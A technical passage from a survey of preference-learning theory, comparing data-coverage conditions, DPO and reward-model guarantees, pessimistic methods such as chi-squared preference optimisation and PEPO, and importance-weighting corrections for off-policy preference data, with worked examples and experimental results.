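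Song and colleagues also use a weaker condition, which applies the same bound only to policies within a given KL divergence ε of the reference model. On a finite set of responses, such a bound always exists, but it can be as large as exp(ε/π(y|x)). The KL divergence averages the logarithm of the ratio over the policy's own samples, so a response that the policy gives fairly rarely adds little to the divergence, even if its ratio is extreme. For example, if the policy gives a response 5% of the time and the reference model gives it once in ten billion tries, that response adds only about 1.0 to the divergence.

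Single-policy coverage concerns only the policy we want to match, normally π*. We can measure it by the largest ratio π*/μ or by the average ratio over the policy's own responses:

$$C^{\pi}=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\mu(y\mid x)}\right]=\sum_y\frac{\pi(y\mid x)^2}{\mu(y\mid x)}$$

The table gives each measure for the four-answer example with μ = π_ref. The KL ball in the second row is just large enough to contain the target policy.

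| Measure | β = 1 | β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Global: largest ratio for any policy | 100 | 100 |
| KL ball: largest ratio for any policy as close as π* | 18 | 51 |
| Single policy: largest ratio π*/π_ref | 8.8 | 34 |
| Single policy: average ratio under π* | 2.3 | 13.8 |

Halving β therefore raises the coverage constant about fourfold when measured by the largest ratio and sixfold when measured by the average, so a developer who weakens the penalty also needs data that covers the target better. The constants can shrink during training if new pairs come from the improving policy. Kim and colleagues analyse this effect in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*.

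All these ratios treat responses as unrelated to one another. Coverage of features instead asks whether the sampled responses vary along the directions that matter for the reward. If a vector φ(y) describes each response and the reward is linear in it, the usual condition is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\phi(y)^{\top}\Sigma_\mu^{-1}\phi(y)\big]\le C,\qquad \Sigma_\mu=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}\big[\phi(y)\phi(y)^{\top}\big]$$

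Song and colleagues give an example with three responses whose features are (1, 0), (½, ½) and (0, 1). The data contain only the first two, so the probability ratio for a policy that gives the third is infinite. But if the first two are equally common in the data, the third's feature coverage is only 10, compared with 2 for each of the others. Comparing the first two is enough to place the third because the features are evenly spaced on a straight line, so the first response's lead over the second must equal the second's lead over the third.

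This definition can mislead when the data are comparisons, though, because Σ_μ is built from the features themselves, while comparisons give information only about differences between features. If we move the third response to (0, 2), its feature coverage is still finite, at 40, but no number of comparisons between the first two responses will determine its reward relative to theirs. For preference data, it is better to use the covariance of the features among responses to the same prompt. Even with good coverage by either measure, a real network may extrapolate poorly, because its reward is not linear in known features.

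### DPO and reward models under the same data

Song and colleagues used these conditions to compare DPO with the classic method of reward modelling and reinforcement learning. For both methods, they require the learned reward (for DPO, the reward that the policy implies) to have a mean squared error of at most ε on responses sampled from the reference model π_ref. They then ask how far the trained policy can fall short of π* on the penalised objective J, computed with the true reward.

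For DPO without global coverage, their answer is that the shortfall can be infinite. Their counterexample has three responses, and π_ref gives only the first two. Consider the policy

$$\pi(y_1)=\pi^*(y_1)\,e^{-\sqrt{\varepsilon}/\beta},\qquad \pi(y_2)=\pi^*(y_2)\,e^{-\sqrt{\varepsilon}/\beta},\qquad \pi(y_3)=1-e^{-\sqrt{\varepsilon}/\beta}$$

The implied rewards of the first two responses are both too low by √ε, so the mean squared error is exactly ε and the policy passes the accuracy test. But π*(y₁) and π*(y₂) add to one, and the policy gives both responses less probability than π* does, so the rest goes to y₃. With ε = 0.01, y₃ gets 9.5% when β = 1 and 63% when β = 0.1. Since π_ref gives y₃ zero probability, the KL divergence is infinite and J is minus infinity.

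With global coverage, DPO does have a guarantee:

$$J(\pi^*)-J(\pi_{\text{DPO}})\le O\big(C_{\text{glo}}\sqrt{\varepsilon}\big)$$

The proof shows that the shortfall is at most the average error in the learned reward difference between a response from π* and a response from the trained policy. We know the size of that error only for responses from π_ref. Switching to the other two policies can multiply the squared error by C_glo for each of the two responses, or C_glo² in total, so taking the square root leaves a factor of C_glo in the bound. The squared error is roughly inversely proportional to the number of comparisons, so if C_glo is ten times as large, the same guarantee requires a hundred times as many comparisons.

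For the classic procedure, Song and colleagues add the assumption that the reward model's scores always lie between −R' and R'. The trained policy then cannot move arbitrarily far:

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{RLHF}}\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big)\le\frac{2R'}{\beta}$$

To see why, we can substitute the exact solution π_ref·exp(r/β)/Z into the definition of the divergence. The divergence then equals the trained policy's average score divided by β, minus log Z. By Jensen's inequality, log Z is at least the reference model's average score divided by β. Since two scores can differ by at most 2R', the divergence is at most 2R'/β. The same argument as for DPO then gives a shortfall of order C_KL·√ε, where C_KL is the coverage constant for the KL ball of radius 2R'/β. C_KL is never larger than C_glo and can be much smaller.

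In the four-answer example the improvement is slight. Subtracting 1.5 from every reward puts the rewards between −1.5 and 1.5, so R' is 1.5 and the radius is 3 at β = 1 and 6 at β = 0.5. The target's actual divergence is much smaller, 0.38 at β = 1 and 1.64 at β = 0.5. The largest divergence any policy can have is 4.6, which is reached by always giving D, so at β = 0.5 the ball contains every policy and C_KL equals the global constant of 100. At β = 1, C_KL is 77.

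The exact solution gives a tighter limit than the KL ball. If the scores span at most 3 points, training cannot multiply any answer's probability by more than 17 at β = 1, or by more than 80 at β = 0.5. The bounded scores limit the damage in this example.

### How much of the separation survives?

Song and colleagues acknowledge that the same counterexample would defeat the classic procedure if the reward model could give y₃ an infinite score. They consider this unrealistic because developers routinely clip or normalise scores, whereas the log ratios inside DPO have no natural limit. But a developer could impose one, and Song and colleagues show that DPO has the same guarantee as the classic procedure if it may choose only among policies with a divergence below 2R'/β. So the theorem depends more on whether a method limits the scores of unseen responses than on whether it uses reinforcement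 learning or DPO.

Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, think it is unclear whether DPO would ever arrive at the bad policy, since the counterexample shows only that the policy meets the accuracy condition. The lemma of Kim and colleagues partly answers this doubt. The bad policy lowers the probabilities of y₁ and y₂ by the same factor, which preserves their ratio, so it exactly minimises the DPO loss if nothing else restricts the policy.

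Whether training gets there is less certain. Training starts from π_ref, and a softmax policy that gives y₃ no probability would need an infinite change in score to give it any. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) defines the DPO loss so that no policy can give probability to responses outside the support of π_ref.

In a real language model, π_ref(y₃) would be tiny instead of zero. If it were one in a billion, giving y₃ 9.5% of the time would add about 1.7 to the KL divergence, which is a substantial but finite loss at β = 1. The shortfall is infinite only because the idealised example sets π_ref(y₃) to zero. A trained network can still give too much probability to untested responses, and how much it gives them depends on its starting point, its shared parameters and how long it trains.

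Gopalan and colleagues also object that global coverage is not sufficient either. In their example, π_ref gives three responses equally often, so no policy can have a ratio above 3. The responses have rewards of 2, 3 and 1. The policy has one adjustable parameter, which can make the first response more likely only by making the second less likely. If all the pairs compare the first response with the third, DPO correctly learns that the first is better and makes it more likely. This makes the second response less likely, although it is the best of the three. At β = 1, the second response's probability falls from 33% to 9%, and the average reward falls from 2.00 to 1.85.

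This does not contradict Song and colleagues' bound, because their accuracy condition is not met when the policy cannot represent the true reward. DPO's failure here also depends on some pairs being compared more often than others. If both responses were drawn independently from this π_ref, the three possible comparisons would be equally common, and DPO would move in the right direction. A bound on π/μ covers only how often individual responses appear, not which ones labellers compare with each other.

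### HyPO, an early repair

Song and colleagues used their diagnosis to design Hybrid Preference Optimization (HyPO). At each step, HyPO computes the DPO loss on a batch of labelled pairs. It also samples fresh responses from the current policy, uses them to estimate the reverse KL divergence, and adds λ times this estimate to the loss. The fresh responses need no labels, so HyPO requires no new judgments or reward model. Sampling them lets the KL penalty apply to responses that are not in the labelled pairs.

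The main test used Pythia models from 2023 and the TL;DR collection of Reddit posts and summaries, with GPT-4 as the judge. With the 1.4-billion-parameter model, HyPO had a win rate of 46.4% and a KL divergence of 27, compared with 42.2% and 45 for DPO. With the 2.8-billion-parameter model, HyPO had a win rate of 50.5% and a divergence of 49, compared with 44.4% and 69 for DPO. The classic procedure still had higher win rates than HyPO. Song and colleagues take this as a sign that coverage does not explain all of reinforcement learning's advantage, and suggest that a separate reward model may generalise better.

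In another experiment, training Llama-3-8B-Instruct for general chat, HyPO's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval was 30.7%, against 28.4% for DPO, but training took 18 hours instead of 3. Here HyPO also had a length penalty that DPO lacked, so we can't tell how much of the difference in win rate comes from the KL term.

The divergences in the summarisation runs show that the theorems are far from giving usable numbers. By Jensen's inequality, the average ratio C^π is at least the exponential of the KL divergence, so a policy with a divergence of 27 has an average ratio above 500 billion. No developer could collect comparisons in proportion to that constant, yet these models learned something from about 93,000 pairs. The network must be generalising from one summary to similar ones, and probability ratios for whole responses don't account for this.

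### Pessimism and the chi-squared penalty

In the table above, covering the target policy alone is far easier than covering every policy. To work with only single-policy coverage, a method must avoid choosing an untested response just because its estimated reward is high. The usual way to do this is pessimism, which lowers a response's estimated reward more when the estimate is more uncertain.

Song and colleagues conjecture that a KL penalty is too weak for this, because a policy with a modest divergence can still have enormous ratios. Huang and colleagues illustrate the problem with an example that has four answers. The reference model gives a₀ half the time, a₁ and a₂ with probability 1/(2n) each, where n is the number of comparisons, and a₃ otherwise. The true rewards are 0.5 for a₀, 1 for a₁ and 0 for the other two. The learner considers only two reward functions, the true one and one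 that swaps the rewards of a₁ and a₂. There is roughly a 13% chance that neither a₁ nor a₂ appears in the comparisons. Both reward functions then fit the data equally well, and the learner may pick the wrong one.

Suppose that happens with n = 1,000 and β = 0.05. DPO then gives the untested a₂ 96% of the time, and the average true reward is 0.02, compared with 0.5 for always giving the well-tested a₀. Every answer in the data has also become less likely, as in likelihood displacement. A larger β prevents this but keeps the policy close to π_ref, and Huang and colleagues prove with a more elaborate construction that no value of β gives DPO a good compromise. Their proof is for the worst case, in which the tie always breaks the wrong way.

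Their remedy, chi-squared preference optimisation or χPO, changes one function in the DPO loss. DPO applies a logarithm to the ratio g = π/π_ref. χPO uses

$$h(g)=g+\log g$$

and clips the resulting difference between the two responses. The logarithm corresponds to the familiar KL penalty, and the added g corresponds to a penalty on the chi-squared divergence, which is the average ratio C^π apart from constants.

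This penalty suits the purpose because the average ratio also governs how far the reward model's accuracy carries over to another policy. If the reward error e(y) has a mean square of ε under π_ref, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\,|e(y)|=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\,|e(y)|\right]\le\sqrt{C^{\pi}\,\varepsilon}$$

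In the four-answer example, the average error under the target policy is therefore at most 1.5 times √ε at β = 1 and 3.7 times √ε at β = 0.5. For a policy that always gives D, the factor is 10. Penalising C^π steers training away from policies that favour responses where the reward model could be badly wrong.

The combined penalty also limits the ratios themselves. If rewards range from 0 to R, the KL-penalised optimum can multiply a response's probability by up to about exp(R/β), while the optimum under the combined penalty can multiply it by at most a factor of order 1 + R/β. With R = 3 and β = 0.1, these limits are roughly 10¹³ and 31.

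Huang and colleagues' main theorem states that, with a suitable β, χPO falls short of any chosen policy π* by no more than

$$J_0(\pi^*)-J_0(\hat\pi)\ \lesssim\ V e^{2R}\sqrt{\frac{C^{\pi^*}\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}}$$

J₀ is the average true reward without any penalty, |Π| is the number of policies the learner can choose from, V bounds the implied reward differences, and δ is the chance that the guarantee fails. The bound depends on the coverage of π* alone. The theorem assumes that both responses come from π_ref, that labellers' choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, and that the policy class contains the optimum under the combined penalty. The best β depends on C^π*, which nobody knows in advance. If β is chosen without knowing C^π*, the bound contains the square of C^π*. The factor e^(2R) is about 403 for rewards between 0 and 3, and the required number of comparisons grows with its square,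 so the theorem is more useful for comparing methods than for planning a dataset.

When the reward model is right, the extra caution from the combined penalty lowers the average reward. In the four-answer example at β = 0.5, the exact optimum under the combined penalty gives D 4% of the time, compared with 34% under the KL penalty alone, and the average reward is 1.04 instead of 2.05. A developer would have to lower β to recover the difference.

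Huang and colleagues compared the two methods by training Pythia-1B on TL;DR, with GPT-4o judging the summaries against a baseline:

| β | Passes over the data | χPO win rate | DPO win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

χPO holds up much better under long training and a weak penalty. But the same β means a stronger total penalty in χPO, and its policy did stay closer to π_ref. When each method uses its best setting, the difference is 0.7 points, which is well within the error. The experiment is good evidence that χPO is less sensitive to bad settings and says little about whether it produces a better model than carefully tuned DPO.

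Without the Bradley–Terry assumption, single-policy coverage is also too little for any method. If labellers can prefer response A to B, B to C and C to A, no reward function describes their choices. A natural aim is then to find a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. Huang and colleagues construct two cases in which the data cover such a policy well, with a largest ratio of at most 2, but every algorithm does badly in at least one of them, however many comparisons it has. Knowing that no other policy beats this one requires comparisons with the policies that might, and the data may not contain them.

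### When nobody knows where the responses came from

χPO's guarantee requires the responses to come from π_ref, but those in public datasets often come from proprietary models that do not reveal their probabilities. Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026), in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, designed a pessimistic method for this case, called PEPO.

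PEPO splits the pairs into L equal parts and trains a separate DPO-style policy on each. To answer a prompt, it adjusts the policies' probabilities to a common scale, takes the lowest one for each response, and rescales the results so that they add up to one. If many pairs contain a response, the policies will roughly agree on it, and taking the minimum will barely lower its probability. If only a few do, the policies will probably disagree, and the minimum will be small. PEPO therefore uses disagreement between the policies to measure uncertainty, without computing μ.

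The guarantee has the same form as χPO's, with a shortfall that grows with the square root of C^π*/n, and it requires no knowledge of C^π*. But it holds only in the tabular setting, where every response to every prompt has its own parameter and learning about one reveals nothing about another. The number of comparisons needed grows with the number of prompts and the square of the number of possible responses, and language has too many possible responses for this to be practical. The theorem also sets the size of the ensemble, which is 21 policies for one prompt with four answers and a 5% chance of failure.

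In their experiments, Barla and colleagues found that two or three policies were enough. They trained on UltraFeedback, whose responses come from a pool of models that includes GPT-4, and measured win rates against each starting model on AlpacaEval 2. DPO's win rate rose during the first few passes over the data and then fell sharply, while PEPO's rose and levelled off. With each method at its best point, the results for two of the models were:

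| Starting model | PEPO | χPO | DPO plus supervised loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 76.1% | 70.7% | 69.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 87.2% | 82.8% | 72.4% |

The last column shows an older pessimistic method, which adds an ordinary supervised loss to DPO. Its guarantee requires the policy class to meet a convexity condition, which language models do not. Huang and colleagues show that the guarantee can fail without this condition.

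PEPO's lead of four to five points over χPO is several times the standard error, and the theory would predict a lead here because the responses did not come from π_ref. But the theorem assumes exact sampling, which draws a response from one policy, accepts or rejects it by comparison with the others, and takes longer the more the policies disagree. For the main experiments, Barla and colleagues used a faster approximation that combines the policies token by token. Averaging over several models often improves results in machine learning for reasons unrelated to pessimism, so these win rates don't show how much of the lead comes from better handling of poorly covered responses.

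PEPO produces a rule for combining several policies instead of a single trained model, so it suits the last stage of training better than an intermediate one. Barla and colleagues leave open whether any DPO-like method can work with only single-policy coverage when μ is unknown and the policy is a general neural network, which is the situation of most developers who train on public preference data.

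## Can importance weights correct for the wrong sampling distribution?

Comparisons are expensive, so developers would rather reuse old pairs than collect new ones each time the policy changes. Importance weighting is the standard statistical tool for this. It gives a pair more influence on the fit if the target policy is more likely to produce it than the original source was, and less if the target policy is less likely to. The correction is exact on average, but it often concentrates nearly all the influence in a handful of pairs, so practical methods use weaker weights that correct only part of the difference.

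### The weight of a labelled pair

Take a prompt x for which the labeller preferred y_w to y_l. The importance weight is the chance of seeing this labelled pair if both responses come from the wanted policy π, divided by the chance of seeing it if both come from μ:

$$w=\frac{\rho(x)\,\pi(y_w\mid x)\,\pi(y_l\mid x)\,P(y_w\succ y_l\mid x)}{\rho(x)\,\mu(y_w\mid x)\,\mu(y_l\mid x)\,P(y_w\succ y_l\mid x)}=\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\mu(y_w\mid x)}\cdot\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\mu(y_l\mid x)}$$

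The prompt and label probabilities cancel, so computing the weight requires no model of the labellers. This assumes new pairs would have the same prompts and labellers as the old ones. The product form also assumes the two responses were drawn independently, which is false if a developer picked the best and worst of several samples.

In the four-answer example, weighting from π_ref to π* at β = 1 gives A, B, C and D weights of 0.44, 1.19, 3.24 and 8.80. The weight of a comparison is the product of its two answers' weights, so a comparison of A with B counts as 0.52 of a pair and a comparison of C with D counts as 28.5 pairs, whichever answer won.

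### When does weighting change the result?

Under the idealised conditions that make the choice of μ irrelevant, weighting makes no difference either, because the true reward minimises the expected loss on each kind of pair separately. With limited data, the weights mostly add noise.

The result does change if the reward model is misspecified, meaning that no setting of its parameters reproduces the preferences behind the data. Suppose a reward model scores answers only by length, at θ points per hundred words, and answers A, B, C and D are 100, 200, 300 and 200 words long. Pairs from π_ref mostly compare A with B, and B, the longer answer, is one point better, so the best fit is θ = 1.01. Only 0.2% of these pairs compare C with D, where D, the shorter answer, is better. Among pairs from π* at β = 0.5, 29% compare C with D, and the best fit is θ = 0.14.

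Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, make this argument in general. With unlimited comparisons from the supervised model, the fit converges to the parameters that best approximate human preferences on that model's responses. Each policy update needs the parameters that are best for the current policy's responses instead. The two agree at the first update and usually differ from then on, so the reward model and the policy updates based on it stay wrong however many comparisons the developers collect. In statistical terms, the estimates are inconsistent. Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling (OCRM) multiplies each pair's loss by its weight:

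$$\min_r\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,\Big[-\log\sigma\big(r(x_i,y_{w,i})-r(x_i,y_{l,i})\big)\Big]$$

As Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge, this does not guarantee that training reaches the best policy. A reward model fitted to one policy's responses is most useful for small steps from that policy, and the length example shows how training can fail when it starts elsewhere. If developers restart from π_ref at β = 0.5 with the corrected θ of 0.14, the nearly flat reward barely moves the policy away from A, and the average true reward is 0.64. The uncorrected θ of 1.01 gives 1.58. But if training continues from π*, with the penalty now measured from π*, the corrected θ raises the average from 2.05 to 2.07 and the uncorrected one lowers it to 2.04.

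### How many pairs are the weighted data worth?

The effective sample size is the number of equally weighted pairs that would be as informative as the weighted set. Since the weights average one, the usual approximation is

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{\mathbb{E}_\mu[w^2]}=\frac{n}{(C^{\pi})^2}$$

C^π is the average ratio from the coverage table, and it appears squared because each pair contains two responses. C^π is 2.26 for π* at β = 1, so 1,000 pairs from π_ref are equivalent to about 196 pairs from π*. At β = 0.5, C^π is 13.8, and the same 1,000 pairs are equivalent to about 5.

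Developers usually estimate this number from the weights in their data, as (Σw)²/Σw², and the estimate tends to be too high. At β = 0.5, a comparison of D with D would have a weight of 1,176, but nine datasets in ten contain no such pair. In those datasets, the estimate is typically near 15 because it omits the largest weight.

The error bound for OCRM depends on the largest possible weight, W. With probability at least 1 − δ, the weighted reward model's expected loss on the current policy's pairs exceeds the best achievable loss by at most

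$$W\left(4\,\mathfrak{R}_n+C_\ell\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}\ln\frac{2}{\delta}}\right)$$

C_ℓ is the largest loss a pair can have, and the Rademacher complexity (the Gothic R in the formula) measures how easily the class of reward models can fit random labels. Both terms in the brackets typically shrink like 1/√n, so the number of pairs needed for a given guarantee grows in proportion to W². In the example, W is 78 at β = 1 and 1,176 at β = 0.5. At β = 0.5, the guarantee would therefore need about 1.4 million times as many pairs as it would with equal weights, while the estimate based on effective sample size is about 191 times as many. The bound shows that the error disappears with unlimited data, but it is too loose for planning a dataset.

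Real responses are harder to reweight than the four answers, because a response's ratio is the product of its tokens' ratios. *Trajectory Density Ratios under Weak Support* (Chen, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the same problem across the sciences, gives the basic result that the average squared weight grows exponentially with length if the token ratios are independent and identically distributed. For example, if each token's ratio averages one under μ with a standard deviation of 0.1, each token multiplies the average squared weight by 1.01.

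| Tokens per response | Average squared weight of a pair | 1,000 pairs are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.2 | 820 |
| 50 | 2.7 | 370 |
| 100 | 7.3 | 137 |
| 200 | 54 | 19 |
| 500 | 21,000 | 0.05 |

A value below one means the approximation has broken down and a few pairs will dominate any real dataset. Tokens in real text are not independent, but trained models can differ from their source even more than this. The HyPO summarisers had average ratios above 500 billion for a single summary, so exact weights would be useless with any dataset a developer could afford.

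### Trading variance for bias

Three common methods reduce the variance of the importance weights. Clipping caps the weights at a maximum. Flattening raises them to a power η between 0 and 1. Length normalisation takes the geometric mean of the token ratios, which is the same as flattening with η = 1/T for a response of T tokens. All three introduce bias, because the weighted pairs no longer represent the target policy.

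*VESPO* (Shen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes this bias as a change in the target distribution. Replacing the weight w with a function φ(w) is the same as weighting exactly towards the distribution proportional to μφ(w). For flattening, that distribution is proportional to μ^(1−η)π^η, a compromise between the source μ and the wanted policy π. If the source is π_ref and the wanted policy is π*, flattening has the same effect as dividing β by η. With η = ½, weights meant for β = 0.5 become those for β = 1.

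The table shows the trade for the target at β = 0.5. The last column gives D's share of the responses after weighting.

| Pair weight | 1,000 pairs are worth | D's share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 1% |
| Flattened with η = ½ | 196 | 9% |
| Clipped at 10 | 93 | 13% |
| Exact | 5 | 34% |

*ReSPO* (2026) points out that length normalisation also makes the strength of the correction depend on response length, not only on how far the policy has moved. If every token has a ratio of 1.02, the exact weight is 1.5 for a response of 20 tokens and about 20,000 for one of 500, but the normalised weight is 1.02 for both. Weighting each token by its own ratio also keeps the variance low, but *Rethinking Importance Sampling in LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) explains that this is biased too, because it ignores how the probability of the rest of the response has changed.

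Most recent work on such weights concerns reinforcement learning, where the samples come from a slightly older version of the policy. The VESPO method replaces clipping with a smooth function of the weight w. For responses that scored above average, the function is w²·exp(3(1 − w)), which is 1 at w = 1, about 0.2 at w = 2 and practically zero at w = 10. VESPO therefore discards the responses that exact weighting would count most. When Shen and colleagues trained Qwen3-30B-A3B on mathematics, splitting each batch of samples into eight successive updates, VESPO reached an average accuracy of 70.0%, compared with 59.1% for the best of three other methods. This is good evidence for suppressing extreme weights when the policy has moved only a few updates. Old preference datasets usually involve a much larger shift, and each pair has one label for two whole responses instead of a score for each.

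### Retraining the reward model in stages

Exact OCRM would need a new reward model after every policy update. Ackermann and colleagues instead retrain it in stages, after every 100,000 training samples, reusing the original comparisons with new weights. They measure the KL penalty from the policy at the start of each stage rather than from the supervised model. They also reset the optimiser and the value network, which predicts the reward during reinforcement learning.

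The first test of OCRM used exact importance weights on a toy problem in which the response is a point in a plane and the reward model is a network with only four hidden units. With ordinary training, the policy improved at first and then stalled as the reward model became inaccurate. Three stages of OCRM produced a policy close to the best possible one.

In the language model experiments, an 8-billion-parameter reward model stood in for human labellers. It both labelled the training pairs and determined how often the final policy's response beat a reference response. The ordinary method in the table is Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the usual reinforcement learning algorithm for this purpose, except for the largest model, which uses a variant called GRPO.

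| Task and model | DPO | PPO or GRPO | OCRM, three stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia-1B | 43.7% | 62.9% | 73.6% |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 76.1% | 80.5% | 89.6% |
| Summaries, Pythia-2.8B | 64.8% | 47.3% | 75.4% |
| Summaries, Pythia-6.9B | 70.3% | 64.9% | 79.8% |
| Chat, Pythia-1B | 12.4% | 21.3% | 24.5% |
| Chat, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 67.6% | 66.1% | 69.5% |

The first row averages three runs and the others come from one run each. The gains are large for summaries and small for chat. With GPT-4.1 nano as both labeller and judge, the summary win rate for Pythia-1B also rose, from 57.0% to 70.4%. Retraining the reward model twice lengthened the whole procedure by about a fifth, from 549 to 653 minutes.

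It is doubtful that much of this comes from the importance weights. In all the language experiments, Ackermann and colleagues divided each pair's probability under the current policy by its probability under a mixture of 90% the old distribution and 10% the current policy, which keeps the ratio below 10. They then raised the ratio to the power 0.001, so no pair can have a weight above 1.0023. Weights below one vary a little more, but even a pair that has become e¹⁰⁰ times less likely keeps a weight of about 0.9. They compare the exponent to taking a geometric mean over tokens, but a geometric mean over their 106-token chat responses would use an exponent of about 0.009.

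Their ablation, a single run of each version with Pythia-1B, suggests the same. PPO won 59.6% of comparisons. Moving the reference of the KL penalty, without changing the reward model, raised this to 67.5%. The full method reached 68.6% with two stages and 71.7% with three. So the moving reference accounts for most of the improvement, and the remaining one to four points reflect both the weights and the retraining of the reward model. A run that retrained the reward model with equal weights would have separated these two effects. In another test, exponents between 0.001 and 0.03 gave win rates from 70.0% to 74.4% with no clear trend, so differences of a few points may be noise.

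### Two ways of weighting DPO

Weighted Preference Optimization (*WPO*; Zhou, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) is an early attempt to make training on off-policy pairs more like training on on-policy ones. If we drew pairs from the current policy and kept only those already labelled in the dataset, each pair would appear in proportion to π(y_w|x)π(y_l|x). *WPO* therefore multiplies each pair's DPO loss by that product. It treats the weight as a constant when computing the gradient, because otherwise the policy could lower its loss by making every response in the data less likely.

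This weight has no μ in the denominator. In an appendix to the OCRM paper, Ackermann and colleagues show that it is a valid correction only if the source sampled every response with equal probability. Otherwise common responses count twice, once because they appear often and once because they have a large weight. In the four-answer example at β = 1, weighting pairs from π_ref by the target's probabilities reduces D's share from 1% to 0.3%, while a valid correction would raise it to 9%. At β = 0.5 the share rises, but to 3% instead of 34%.

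The weight that Zhou and colleagues use in practice is much flatter:

$$w(x,y)=\exp\left(\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t}\log\frac{\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\sum_{v}\pi(v\mid x,y_{<t})^2}\right)$$

Here |y| is the number of tokens, and the denominator is the average probability of a token drawn from the policy at that point. Dividing by this average gives weights near one to responses typical of the policy's own samples, even for prompts where the policy spreads its probability over many tokens. On UltraFeedback, with Mistral-7B, the length-adjusted AlpacaEval 2 win rate was 20.6% for DPO, 22.0% for WPO without this adjustment and 24.4% with it. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, WPO raised the rate from 28.2% to 33.8%.

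Other models wrote the UltraFeedback responses, so a proper ratio was not available. Ackermann and colleagues accept that assuming a uniform source may be reasonable then. In their own experiments, the source was known, and WPO's advantage mostly disappeared. They describe a consistent improvement over DPO, but WPO was ahead in only three of the six combinations of task and model.

Zhou and colleagues also weighted pairs by only one of the two responses. Using the rejected response alone worked about as well as using both, while using the preferred response alone usually did worse than plain DPO. These results are hard to explain if weighting helps by matching the policy's distribution, since that would require both factors. A simpler explanation is that training gains little from pushing down responses the policy would hardly ever give.

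In *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) propose IS-DPO, which multiplies the DPO loss by the product of the two responses' ratios π/π_ref and caps that product at a constant. They prove that without the cap, the weighted loss is an unbiased estimate of the DPO loss on pairs from the current policy if the two models have the same support.

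Nguyen and colleagues want that loss because of a penalty implicit in DPO. Near the start of training, the DPO loss is approximately a term that favours the preferred response plus a term that penalises the squared difference between the two log ratios. If the pairs come from the current policy, the gradient of the squared term is proportional to that of the reverse KL divergence, so it pulls the policy back towards π_ref as intended. With pairs from π_ref, this holds only while the policy is still close to π_ref. In an example with four answers, they found that at small β the unweighted gradient could point away from the KL gradient, while the weighted one stayed close to it.

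They tested the method with Llama-3.2-3B. In summarisation with a weak penalty, DPO's win rate peaked after 30% to 40% of the data and then fell, while IS-DPO kept improving or levelled off at a KL divergence of about 30. A cap of about 2.7 worked best, with a win rate near 92%. On Anthropic's dialogue data, IS-DPO won 74.0% of comparisons judged by a GPT-4 model, against 71.1% for DPO and 67.2% for χPO. On AlpacaEval 2, the win rates were 5.8% for DPO, 6.3% for IS-DPO and 6.9% for χPO.

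These results support the method as a safeguard against training too long more than as a way to correct the distribution. During training, both responses in many pairs became less likely, so the average ratio fell and fewer pairs affected the updates. Nguyen and colleagues compare this to early stopping. For the dialogue data and UltraFeedback, the responses also did not come from π_ref, so the weights differed from those in the theorem.

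### Responses with no usable weight

Weighting cannot help with a response that never appears in the data. In the four-answer example, 13% of datasets with 100 pairs contain no D. The weights for β = 0.5 then average about 0.44 instead of 1, a useful warning sign that rescaling the weights to average 1 would hide. Nguyen and colleagues consider it an advantage that IS-DPO makes no direct update to missing responses, since the data include no labels for them. But plain DPO makes no direct update to them either, and adding positive weights does not determine the probabilities that the DPO loss leaves undetermined.

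Calculating the weight also requires each response's probability under its source, which developers often don't know for closed models' answers and never know for human-written text. Barla and colleagues avoided the problem by using disagreement between policies, but a developer can also estimate the weight by training a classifier to tell the wanted pairs from the available ones, using equal numbers of each. If the classifier gives a pair probability c of being the wanted kind, the estimated weight is c/(1 − c). A pair with c = 0.9 gets a weight of 9, but when c is close to one, small errors in it change the weight greatly, since c = 0.99 gives 99 and c = 0.999 gives 999. Given the 97% accuracy of the classifier that recognised five chat models' answers, many weights between different models would probably be this extreme or close to zero.

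*A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (Xia, Xia and colleagues, 2026) uses estimated weights in a setting where errors in the weights do less damage. The data consist of many pairs from the supervised model, labelled by a biased AI judge, and fewer pairs from another source with reliable labels. The method, DB-DPO, computes the DPO loss on the AI-labelled pairs and subtracts an estimate of the error caused by the AI labels. To get this estimate, the AI judge also labels the reliable pairs. DB-DPO then takes the difference between the loss with the AI labels and the loss with the reliable ones, and weights each difference by the estimated pair ratio. In the paper's error bound, the error in the weights is multiplied by the square root of the rate at which the AI labels and reliable labels disagree, so poor weights matter less when the AI judge is usually right.

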